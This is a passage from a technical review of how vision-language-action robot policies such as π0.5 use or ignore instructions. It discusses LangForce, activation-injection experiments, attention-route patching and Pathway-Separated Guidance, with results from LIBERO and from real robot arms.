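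In the remaining pilot, they trained on the Bridge and RT-1 demonstrations and tested in SimplerEnv, the simulator from the coke can test. The policy trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained with them, but its success rate in the simulator was close to 0%.

A policy that never received instructions can show how much the scenes reveal, but not whether a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues nevertheless read all three results as evidence of a vision shortcut. The SimplerEnv result is even evidence against one, because the ordinary model could hardly have succeeded 55.2% of the time there if it had learned to act on vision alone.

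LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the input of the vision-language model. The action module receives the model's output only at these tokens, so everything that influences the action has to pass through them. In this kind of model, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. The order of the input therefore controls what the queries contain:

- **Image, instruction, queries.** The queries can use both inputs. This is the actual policy, and the only order used when the robot runs.
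- **Image, queries, instruction.** The queries can use only the image, which gives the vision-only prior.

Training combines the two:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{prior}}-\beta\big[\log p(\ell\mid o,h)-\log p(\ell\mid o)\big].$$

The first two terms are flow-matching losses for the two orders, with $\lambda=0.3$. The prior's loss updates only the action module, so that the vision-language model doesn't learn the shortcut from it. In the last term, $\beta=0.1$ and $h$ is the output at the queries in the vision-only order. The bracketed expression is meant to be the logarithm of the language term in Bayes' rule. It should be large when the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does.

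The implementation doesn't quite match this idea. In the vision-only order, $h$ is computed from the image, so it can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. Training also treats $\log p(\ell\mid o)$ as a constant, to stop the model from enlarging the difference by getting worse at predicting instructions. That term therefore has no effect on the weights. In practice, the bracket rewards the queries for extracting whatever the image reveals about the instruction, and the derivation doesn't explain why that should make the policy use the instruction.

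LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal. In SimplerEnv, the queries alone gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training objective. The paper's discussion of this comparison puts the final score at 63.5%, while its tables give 66.5%. A simpler objective, which rewarded the model for predicting the instruction from the image without the queries, reached only 56.9%.

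On a real arm, LangForce put the requested vegetable in place in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. With a block whose color wasn't in the training data, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2. None of these tests involved a new task in a scene where the policy had already learned to do something else, so they don't show how often a LangForce policy would still take the soup when asked for the sauce.

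Lian and colleagues also measured how well the models predict the instruction from the image, but the result is hard to interpret. On LIBERO-Goal, LangForce had an average error of 9.47 nats per token, against 8.51 for the ordinary model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Both models were very bad at the task, since someone who knew the ten possible instructions and guessed among them with equal probability would have an error of only $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats for the whole sentence. Lian and colleagues take LangForce's higher error as a sign that it stays properly uncertain about what the robot has been asked to do, but when both models predict this badly, the difference between them reveals little about that uncertainty.

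Lian and colleagues regard better data as the fundamental solution and recommend recording several tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues' results with one or two extra demonstrations support that advice.

### Reversing a habit in newer systems

Some developers now test whether their own models follow instructions that go against habits in the training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter successor to π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, and reports that a model will often ignore language in a scene where the robot always did the same thing in the training data. The developers tested for this in two ways. In the training data for clearing a table, the robot put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a bin for dirty dishes. In "Reverse Bussing", they asked the robot to put the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash bin. In the other test, they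 asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had only collected demonstrations in the opposite direction.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did significantly better than their earlier models on both tasks. This is stronger evidence of instruction following than a high score on familiar tasks, because a policy that repeated its trained behavior would fail. But two tasks are a small sample, and a model that learned the behavior from varied data may be easier to redirect than one fine-tuned on 50 nearly identical demonstrations.

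Several things could explain the improvement. π0.7 trained on more varied data than its predecessors, with detailed descriptions of each step. It can also receive a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates this image from the current view and the instruction. The image turns "put the cup in the trash" into a visual target, so, as with masking, another model interprets part of the instruction for the action model. In tests with unusual requests, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", these images improved performance further.

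Tests with new instructions don't always show whether a policy can depart from what it usually did in a scene. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a product page for an older model, lists average progress scores of 0.83 for familiar conditions and 0.76 for instruction generalization. This small drop is encouraging for new wording, but a policy could achieve it without ever having to act against its habits.

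## Activation injection: replaying one task's computation in another scene

Changing the instruction can show that a policy follows the scene instead, but not what the network computes from the scene. Grant and colleagues investigated this by copying activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next, from one task into another. They first published the study in March 2026, and in the revised November version they conclude that fine-tuned VLAs store motor programs, whole learned motions that lead to fixed coordinates in the workspace. On this account, the scene usually determines which program runs, and the action expert carries it out regardless of where the objects are.

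### Overwriting the action expert

The method has four steps:

1. The policy does task A while software records the activations of certain layers, each time the policy computes a chunk of actions.
2. The robot starts again in the scene for task B, usually with the instruction for task B.
3. Each time the policy computes a chunk, the software overwrites the same layers with the activations from the same point in task A.
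4. The researchers compare the arm's actions with those of normal runs of task A and task B.

In the main π0.5 tests, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two actions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Let $a_{\text{inj}}$ be the actions under injection, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the actions in normal runs of the two tasks. The score is

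$$\Delta=\cos(a_{\text{inj}},a_A)-\cos(a_{\text{inj}},a_B).$$

If the two similarities are 0.70 and 0.30, then $\Delta=0.40$ and the episode counts as an override by task A. If they are 0.42 and 0.40, the difference is only 0.02. Grant and colleagues treat any difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as a tie and leave it out. The override rate is therefore

$$\frac{\#(\Delta>0.05)}{\#(\Delta>0.05)+\#(\Delta<-0.05)}.$$

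They also report a rate that includes ties, which is the share of all episodes with $\Delta>0$.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate without ties | With ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% (no tie rule) | 0% |

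Ties hardly matter for π0.5, but they change the result for X-VLA completely. If only 39.5% of its episodes lean toward task A at all, the 99.8% can describe only about two fifths of them. (X-VLA's rate with ties is 52.8% if the comparison uses the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions.)

A policy that moved at random would score about 50%, because its actions would be as likely to resemble one task as the other. GR00T's 57.0% is only slightly higher and averages very different results: 85.6% on Goal, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages 78.6% for injection into its action expert and 25.6% for injection into its vision-language backbone. After injection into the backbone, the arm tended to stall instead of going to the wrong place.

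Cosine similarity compares directions, so a high override rate doesn't mean the arm completed task A or even followed its whole path. Grant and colleagues therefore also aligned the gripper's paths in 338 π0.5 episodes and measured the distances between them. The injected run's path was closer to task A's in 91% of Goal episodes and 86% of Spatial episodes, but in only 46% of the 24 Long episodes. They attribute the Long result to injected runs that ended early.

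### Tests on a UR10e arm

The team then fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The policy succeeded in 76% of ordinary trials. They injected activations between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm did the task whose activations they injected:

| Condition | Block task injected, instruction for the toy | Toy task injected, instruction for the blocks |
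|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failed trials with the toy, the arm first reached for the toy and went elsewhere only after failing to grasp it, so the injection had redirected the arm in these trials too.

The researchers also moved the object for the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm and injected the activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm grasped and released at the recorded positions. If those positions were empty, the gripper closed on air. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong color order. A displacement of about a centimeter was enough to make the grasp fail.

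Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the motor program is tied to workspace coordinates. This would explain why policies fail in LIBERO-PRO when the objects move. The scene would still look familiar enough to trigger the usual motion to the usual place.

### A replay that the scene can't change

The 50 trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because the injection prevents the scene from affecting the action. π0.5 starts from random noise $x_0$ and adds ten predicted velocities $v_k$, each multiplied by 0.1:

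$$a=x_0+0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k .$$

The velocities come from the action expert's last layer. Overwriting that layer replaces them with the recorded velocities $v_k^A$, which gives

$$a_{\text{inj}}=x_0^B+0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k^A=a_A+(x_0^B-x_0^A).$$

If both runs start from the same noise, the last term disappears and the action is exactly the recorded one, whatever the cameras show. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and they reused the recorded noise on the UR10e. Replaying the arm's recorded motor commands would therefore also have sent it to the old positions in all 50 trials. The test shows that the overwrite worked, but not that the policy would ignore a displaced object without the overwrite.

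The most relevant control is the same policy without injection, which reached the displaced object in its new position when given the instruction for that object. So on the UR10e, it did use its cameras to adjust where it went, at least when the object moved 10 to 15 cm. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinate locking is a property of the injected program.

Their other controls address different objections:

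- **Random activations.** Random activations of the same size produced an override rate of 45.5% in 200 simulated episodes, about what chance would give. This rules out the possibility that any large disturbance makes π0.5 do task A.
- **Unnatural activations.** The recorded activations are unusual in the new scene, which might itself cause strange behavior. The random activations are at least as unusual and don't reproduce task A.
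- **Less training data.** π0.5 followed task A in 54 of 54 episodes whether the team had fine-tuned it on 168 or 1,693 demonstrations. But overwriting the last layer should have this effect on any version of π0.5, including one that finds objects perfectly.
- **Shuffled steps.** With the recorded steps in random order, the override rate was still 87%. If task A is mostly to the left and task B to the right, even disordered steps from task A point more to the left. So a high rate doesn't require a coherent motor program.

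None of these controls shows what the policy would do without the overwrite. Weaker injections are somewhat more informative, because they leave part of the live computation in place. When the team mixed recorded and live activations equally, 34 of 35 episodes counted as overrides. With a quarter of the recorded signal, only 4 did, and the arm still completed task B in 19. But mixing activations this late in the network may do little more than average the two motions.

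SmolVLA offers another partial test of whether the override rate partly measures how completely an injection cuts off the current scene. The researchers could overwrite only part of what each of its layers passes on, so information about the scene still got through. Its action expert had a lower override rate than π0.5, and on MetaWorld the model did the recorded task in only 12.4% of episodes. This fits the idea, although SmolVLA also differs from π0.5 in other ways.

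"Workspace coordinates" may also not be the right description. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position. Replaying those changes reaches the recorded place only if the arm starts from the recorded pose. If it started 5 cm to the left, it would presumably end 5 cm to the left. Grant and colleagues note that they haven't distinguished absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene. They didn't try shifting the whole simulated scene, which would distinguish the two.

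Some of the evidence from unmodified policies does support the claim. Changing the object's name in a fixed LIBERO scene had no detectable effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up. On one of the Long tasks, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one block but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighboring blocks. This sharp boundary suggests the policy is brittle around particular layouts, though a success rate alone doesn't show where the arm went.

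### Information that the network has but may not use

The classifiers that Grant and colleagues used to identify the type of prompt are probes, simple models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. They worked almost perfectly even where the instruction barely affected the arm. But distinguishing a blank prompt from a full sentence is easy, and a probe can do it even if the network doesn't represent which object the robot should pick up. Probes for the goal itself did worse on π0.5, with a peak accuracy of 76% in the backbone and 66% in the action expert.

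Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the policy uses it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws this distinction and edits activations to test whether a policy uses what a probe can read. In *STAGE* (2026), a preliminary test on OpenVLA copied activations produced by an instruction naming a different target into one middle layer. The model's action moved toward the action for the new target in only 37% of 100 examples. The paper describes this as weak transfer to the action but cautions that it doesn't prove the model ignores the information.

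Grant and colleagues found a stronger effect when they edited the instruction's activations in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then copied in the activations that the real instruction had produced in one layer of the backbone. With the copied activations, π0.5 succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without them and 139 with the real instruction. Adding a single fixed direction to the activations gave 113 successes, and a random direction of the same size gave 6. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

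So π0.5 uses the instruction when the task requires it. The later layers can still use the current images after these edits, so the edits are more informative than overwriting the action expert's output. But the researchers restored a goal only in the scene where they had recorded it. They didn't test whether the edit could overcome a conflicting instruction or guide the arm to an object in a new place.

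### Copying the name or copying the place

A better test copies activations between scenes in which the objects have changed places. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this with π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers copy activations from a run in which the two fruits have swapped places. Where the arm should go depends on what those activations contain:

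| Content of the copied activations | The other run asked for the banana (left) | The other run asked for the apple (right) |
|---|---|---|
| The positions of both fruits | Right | Right |
| The name of the requested fruit | Right | Left |
| The location of the target | Left | Right |

The requested fruit's name and the target's location thus predict opposite movements in both columns. For example, if the activations contain only the name "banana", the arm should go right, where the banana is in the current scene, but if they contain the banana's location in the other run, it should go left.

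Copying early-layer activations at the object's name from the other run sent the planned path to that object's position in the current scene. In later layers, the text activations carried the target's location from the other run. The action expert received mostly this location information, through a band of one to three layers.

These results suggest that π0.5 can combine an object's name with the current image before it computes the motion. They also help explain why the arm returned to the old place in the UR10e replay. Copying late activations transfers a location even if the policy first found it by sight, so the arm's return doesn't show whether the policy had memorized the location.

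However, the scenes came from a real robot setup, not from LIBERO, and fine-tuning on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations could make a policy rely less on images. The study also covers only 13 pairs of objects in two positions each. Its patching tests examine the path the policy plans at the start of an episode, before the arm moves.

### Changing the instruction on recorded data

Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) also copied activations, but kept the images fixed and changed only the instruction. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's Long suite. They altered the instructions in five ways:

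- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- removing the whole instruction

For each altered instruction, they restored the activations from the original instruction in one layer of the action expert and measured

$$\text{effect}(\text{layer})=\mathcal L(\text{altered run with that layer restored})-\mathcal L(\text{altered run}).$$

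The loss $\mathcal L$ is the flow-matching error on the demonstrated actions. If restoring a layer lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.40, the effect is −0.10, and that layer's response to the instruction matters for the prediction.

Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to reversed directions, but only weakly to instructions that named absent objects. For GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results compatible with Grant and colleagues' finding that policies can often recover the usual behavior from vision alone. Shi and colleagues likewise found that editing the instruction had limited influence on π0.5 and OpenVLA, which often still performed the original task.

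The layer-by-layer results are more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. To save time, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching, and checked selected layers by replacing the activations directly. The estimates correlated with the checks at 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions, several of π0.5's layers had an estimated effect near zero or slightly positive, while the direct test gave a much larger negative effect. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, warns more generally that methods built for language models can produce plausible numbers for VLAs that no longer mean the same thing.

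Prediction error on recorded data also differs from behavior in a rollout, where the policy's actions determine what it observes next. Suppose the demonstrator put a mug on the left plate, and the altered instruction asks for the right one. A model that correctly predicts a motion to the right will have a larger error, because its prediction is still compared with the demonstrated motion to the left. So will a model that wrongly predicts a motion between the plates. A larger error therefore shows that the instruction affected the prediction, but not whether the predicted motion was correct for that instruction.

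If the object is absent, there is no correct motion to compare with. A small effect means the model's prediction stayed close to the demonstrated action, as it would if the model were using a scene shortcut. But the recordings may also make the instruction look less important than it is. Halfway through a demonstration, the arm is already approaching the right object, so the images and the arm's pose may be enough to predict the next movement.

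Averaging over time steps can hide important decisions too. Suppose the instruction matters in only 5% of the steps, when the arm chooses its next target, and a wrong instruction doubles the error in those steps. If every step otherwise had the same error, the average would rise by only 5%, even though the robot might choose the wrong object every time. A model's predictions can also change noticeably while the arm still completes the task. π0.5 reacted strongly to empty instructions in Wulff and Cangelosi's tests, but it still succeeds in more than half of its rollouts on the Long suite with a blank instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi list rollouts as a next step for finding out whether the models use the instruction appropriately.

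## Moving the named object: where the arm goes and why

Grant and colleagues overwrote the policy's activations, which guaranteed that the arm would return to recorded positions. A more direct test is to leave the policy unmodified, move the object named in the instruction, and record where the gripper closes.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, found that π0 ties object names to the places where the objects stood in the demonstrations. In one test, orange juice stood in the wine bottle's usual place in the LIBERO-Goal scene, and the bottle stood where the cream cheese used to be. Li steered π0 with text latents, the activations at the instruction's words averaged over a task's demonstrations. With the latents and word embeddings from a wine-bottle task, the arm went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice, although the bottle was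 within reach. The steered policy succeeded 85% of the time on four tasks of this kind. All Goal tasks share one scene, so the choice of place must have come from the text.

Li's two tests with ordinary instructions are harder to interpret because the instruction and the scene are both associated with the same target location. In the Object suite, the target is always at either the center or the top right. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every center task and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every top-right task, and four VLAs still succeeded in 86% to 99% of episodes. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four failed every time, and the arm picked up whatever was in the old location. OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well on Object with a blank instruction, so its 99% probably reflects the scene.

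### Two changes that separate the shortcuts

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* distinguishes the two shortcuts by changing five Object tasks in two ways. The Position test, taken from LIBERO-PRO, swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction. The Task-paired test keeps the scene but replaces the instruction with the training instruction for a different object on the table.

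Suppose the robot always picked up soup from the center of one scene. Butter also stands in that scene, near the edge, but in its own demonstrations it stood at the top right. Someone now asks for the butter in the soup scene:

| Policy | Position: soup moved, soup requested | Task-paired: soup scene, butter requested |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the object in the image | The soup's new place | The butter, near the edge |
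| Scene shortcut | Center | Center |
| Instruction shortcut | Center | Top right |

The Position test exposes both shortcuts but can't distinguish them. In the Task-paired test, each policy goes somewhere different.

The team ran both tests on six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, and OpenVLA-OFT each had 100 episodes per test, and the other four each had 200.

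| Model | Position: old place | Position: moved object | Task-paired: scene's usual place | Task-paired: requested object's training place | Task-paired: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

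(The remaining episodes ended elsewhere.) OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA therefore show the scene shortcut, and the three π models show the instruction shortcut. Only π0.5 ever reached the moved object.

LIBERO-CF couldn't detect the instruction shortcut because it tracks only two objects. An arm that goes to where the requested object used to be reaches a third object instead, and touches neither of the two that are tracked.

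The instruction shortcut in these tests may be very simple. The suite has only two training places, so one bit per instruction is enough to choose between them. Even so, a policy choosing at random would go to the right training place about half the time, while π0 did so 197 times out of 200.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior across all four LIBERO suites. In 381 episodes with changed scenes or instructions, π0.5 followed a familiar behavior 69% of the time and at least approximately followed the new requirement 27% of the time. The familiar behavior usually belonged to the original task, but in 15% of all episodes it came from another training task. GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviors in 73% of its episodes.

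Tests by Chen and colleagues also help settle whether a policy returns to fixed coordinates. In nine episodes, they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, π0.5 went to the wrong object, which was now near the target's old place, but adjusted its motion to that object's exact position. So π0.5 used the instruction to select a region of the table and the images to guide the arm within it.

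### Where the object's name points

A policy might return to the old place because it can't find the named object, or because something else overrides what it has found. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* investigates this by measuring name attention, the attention from an object's name to the image patches showing that object. A value of 1 means that these patches get as much attention as the average patch.

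They moved nine objects and compared the attention under each object's own name with the attention to the same patches when the instruction named something else:

| Model | Own name | Another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The second column is a control, since a conspicuous object might attract attention regardless of the instruction. Only π0.5 has a value that is well above average and depends on the right name. For example, when the wine bottle moved, the share of π0.5's name attention at the bottle's new location rose from 0% to 30%.

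The three π models diverge during robot pretraining. All of them start from PaliGemma, whose name attention follows a moved object. After pretraining on robot data, name attention to the moved object stays at a similar level in the π0.5 base model but falls below the image average in the π0 and π0-FAST base models. The difference can't come from fine-tuning on LIBERO, which happens later and uses the same demonstrations for all three. π0.5's more diverse pretraining data is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

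A policy can attend to the requested object without moving the arm to it. In the Task-paired scenes, π0.5's name attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the average, yet the gripper closed on that object in only 2 of 200 episodes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar gap in other tests, where policies often failed to switch to a new target when the instruction changed, even though information about that target could still be recovered from their activations.

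### Cutting two routes to the action

The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction's words. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the words, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* gives earlier evidence that the image route can carry a target's location. Its researchers copied π0.5's image tokens between two runs with identical images but instructions naming different objects. Copying from intermediate layers redirected the planned path toward the other object, so those tokens must have picked up information from the instruction. The same swap has no effect in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, where image tokens can't attend to the instruction that follows them.

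The *Seeing Is Not Reaching* team blocked each route in turn, in every layer, and repeated the Position test with π0.5. Each row covers 200 episodes:

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column is a strict count of reaches. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object in the suite's other training location, where a policy could send the arm by using the wrong memorized location. The team excluded those reaches, so completed tasks can outnumber counted reaches.

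With the image route cut, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so the location it finds in the image does influence the arm. With the direct route cut, it reached the object more than twice as often as with both routes intact. The direct route therefore mostly steers the arm toward the object's old location, often overriding the image route.

In another experiment, the image tokens received the instruction for the orange juice, while the action tokens received the instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed at the second object's location in training. It never did so when the action tokens received the juice instruction or no instruction. This supports the idea that the direct route can carry a remembered location.

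The conflict doesn't show in familiar scenes because both routes lead the arm to the same place. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. In a larger repeat with the image route blocked, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Shi and colleagues had already found that π0.5 succeeds in at least 96.5% of Goal, Spatial and Object episodes when its action tokens can't attend to the text. On Long, however, the same block lowered success from 93.5% to 39.0%, so the policy sometimes needs the direct route.

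The "direct" route from the instruction to the actions may also carry visual information. In π0.5, the instruction's words attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the words could carry a location taken from the image. They evidently contributed little location information here, since blocking the image route removed all 29 reaches.

The cuts also don't completely separate memory from sight. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still closed its gripper at the old place 61 times. Blocking the direct route had almost no effect on π0, which still made 198 of 200 closes at the old place. Blocking both routes reduced that number to 128 and moved 69 closes to the suite's other training place. π0's image tokens must therefore help carry the remembered place, so the image route is a poor source of grounding in that model.

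### Pathway-Separated Guidance

If one route helps and the other hurts, a correction should treat them separately. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) does this while the robot is running, without any retraining. At each of π0.5's ten flow-matching steps, PSG computes the ordinary velocity $v$ and two altered versions:

- $v_{\text{no image route}}$, for which tokens from the main camera can't attend to the object names in the instruction
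- $v_{\text{no direct route}}$, for which the action tokens can't attend to the instruction

The differences estimate what each route contributes:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no image route}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct route}}.$$

PSG then amplifies the grounding effect $v_g$ and subtracts the direct effect $v_d$:

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d .$$

Setting $a=b=0$ gives the original policy. The experiments used $a=5$ and $b=1$. PSG changes only the six numbers that control position and orientation, not the gripper's opening and closing.

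In a one-dimensional example, the soup has moved to the right, the positive direction, and its old place is on the left. The image route contributes $+1$ and the direct route $-2$. If everything else contributes zero and the effects add, the original velocity is $1-2=-1$, toward the old place.

| Method | Calculation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | $1-2$ | −1 |
| Whole instruction amplified by 1.5 | $1.5\times(-1)$ | −1.5 |
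| Direct effect removed ($a=0$, $b=1$) | $-1-(-2)$ | +1 |
| PSG with $a=1$, $b=1$ | $-1+1-(-2)$ | +2 |

Fang and colleagues' CAG amplifies the whole instruction. Because the instruction's total effect points the wrong way, any amplification factor above 1 makes the error larger. Weighting the two effects that make up this total separately can reverse the direction. In a real network the two effects interact, so the differences that PSG measures only approximate their contributions.

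### Results against whole-instruction guidance

The team compared PSG with the training-free version of CAG on the same π0.5 model. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached the requested object, then the percentage in which it completed the task:

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, positions swapped | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
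| Goal, objects moved | 75.8 / 33.2 | 66.8 / 26.6 | 87.0 / 40.8 |
| Spatial, objects moved | 90.0 / 45.2 | 90.0 / 45.8 | 90.0 / 52.4 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new requests | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |
| Original LIBERO | – / 96.7 | – / 87.7 | – / 95.2 |

(For tasks without a grasp, such as opening a drawer, a reach means first touching the right thing.)

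The results for the alphabet soup were much like the example on the line. With CAG, the arm reached for the soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been. PSG raised the count to 42. But whole-instruction guidance can also help. For the orange juice, CAG raised reaches from 14 to 47 in 50 episodes, and PSG raised them to 50. On LIBERO-CF's Spatial tasks, CAG reached the requested object slightly more often than PSG.

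The gain on Object is reliable for these tasks. PSG added 153 reaches in 500 episodes and lost none that the original policy had made. The team chose the weights using some of the same tasks and starting arrangements, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in the 280 episodes that shared neither. A repeat with different noise gave almost the same improvement.

Both corrections contribute. In a separate set of 200 Object episodes, π0.5 reached the target 42 times. Removing the direct effect alone raised this to 75, amplifying grounding alone raised it to 89, and PSG raised it to 105. With the direct effect removed, the exact amount of amplification mattered little, as the policy reached the target between 98 and 107 times for values of $a$ from 1 to 8.

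A trained alternative called RSS did better on Object, reaching the moved target in 78.8% of episodes and completing the task in 54.8%. RSS also amplifies the whole instruction, but it uses a version of π0.5 that its developers fine-tuned themselves. Amplifying the whole instruction can therefore work with a different underlying policy. PSG has the advantage of needing no new training, and its average success rate over the three suites with moved objects was close to that of RSS (44.7% for PSG and 46.1% for RSS).

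PSG needs more computation because, for each chunk, it runs the backbone twice instead of once and the action expert 30 times instead of 10. On one graphics card, a chunk took about 0.25 seconds, compared with about 0.16 for the original policy and 0.24 for CAG. PSG doesn't need an object detector or a second policy in memory.

### Failures that remain

PSG can only amplify grounding that the policy already has. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's name attention is no stronger on the right object than elsewhere, and PSG added no reaches in the Position test. In π0, name attention doesn't locate moved objects at all, and PSG produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes.

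Distance is another limit. The team moved each of ten objects to six new places and grouped the results by how far the object had moved:

| Distance moved | Episodes | Reaches, π0.5 | Reaches, with PSG | Successes, π0.5 | Successes, with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 200 | 179 | 196 | 105 | 107 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 143 | 16 | 67 | 8 | 28 |
| Over 30 cm | 246 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 7 |

π0.5 handles small moves fairly well on its own. The researchers suggest that visual feedback works mainly at close range, because the action tokens attend less to the target when the gripper is farther from it. An arm that has already set off for the old place may then get little correction from a distant object. This would also explain how π0 can reach some objects after short moves even though its name attention doesn't follow them.

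Reaching the object isn't enough to complete the task. With PSG, the gripper closed on the moved orange juice in all 50 episodes, but the juice ended up in the basket in only 7. In Goal scenes with the target moved more than 30 cm, the team replaced the grounding effect with an artificial push toward the target's true position. The reach rate rose from 50% with PSG to 81%, but the success rate rose only from 13% to 18%. Much of the remaining difficulty in these scenes must lie in grasping or carrying the object from an unfamiliar place. All of these tests took place in simulation with one type of arm.

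Retraining can address the cause more directly. Chen and colleagues add demonstrations in which a changed scene requires a different motion for the same instruction. For LIBERO, they mirror or shift a scene, transform the recorded path to match, replay it, and keep the replays that succeed. This avoids the limitation of LIBERO-Plus's training data, which reused the original motions. The policy also trains on each demonstration and its altered version in the same update.

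With this training, π0.5's average success rate after position swaps in LIBERO-PRO rose from 36% to 59%. On a real UR5e arm, successes at new positions rose from 3 out of 40 trials to 35 out of 40, with each policy trained on 400 demonstrations.

The altered scenes have to look different enough from the originals for the policy to distinguish which motion is correct. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, but the correct motion changed. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, restored the success rate.
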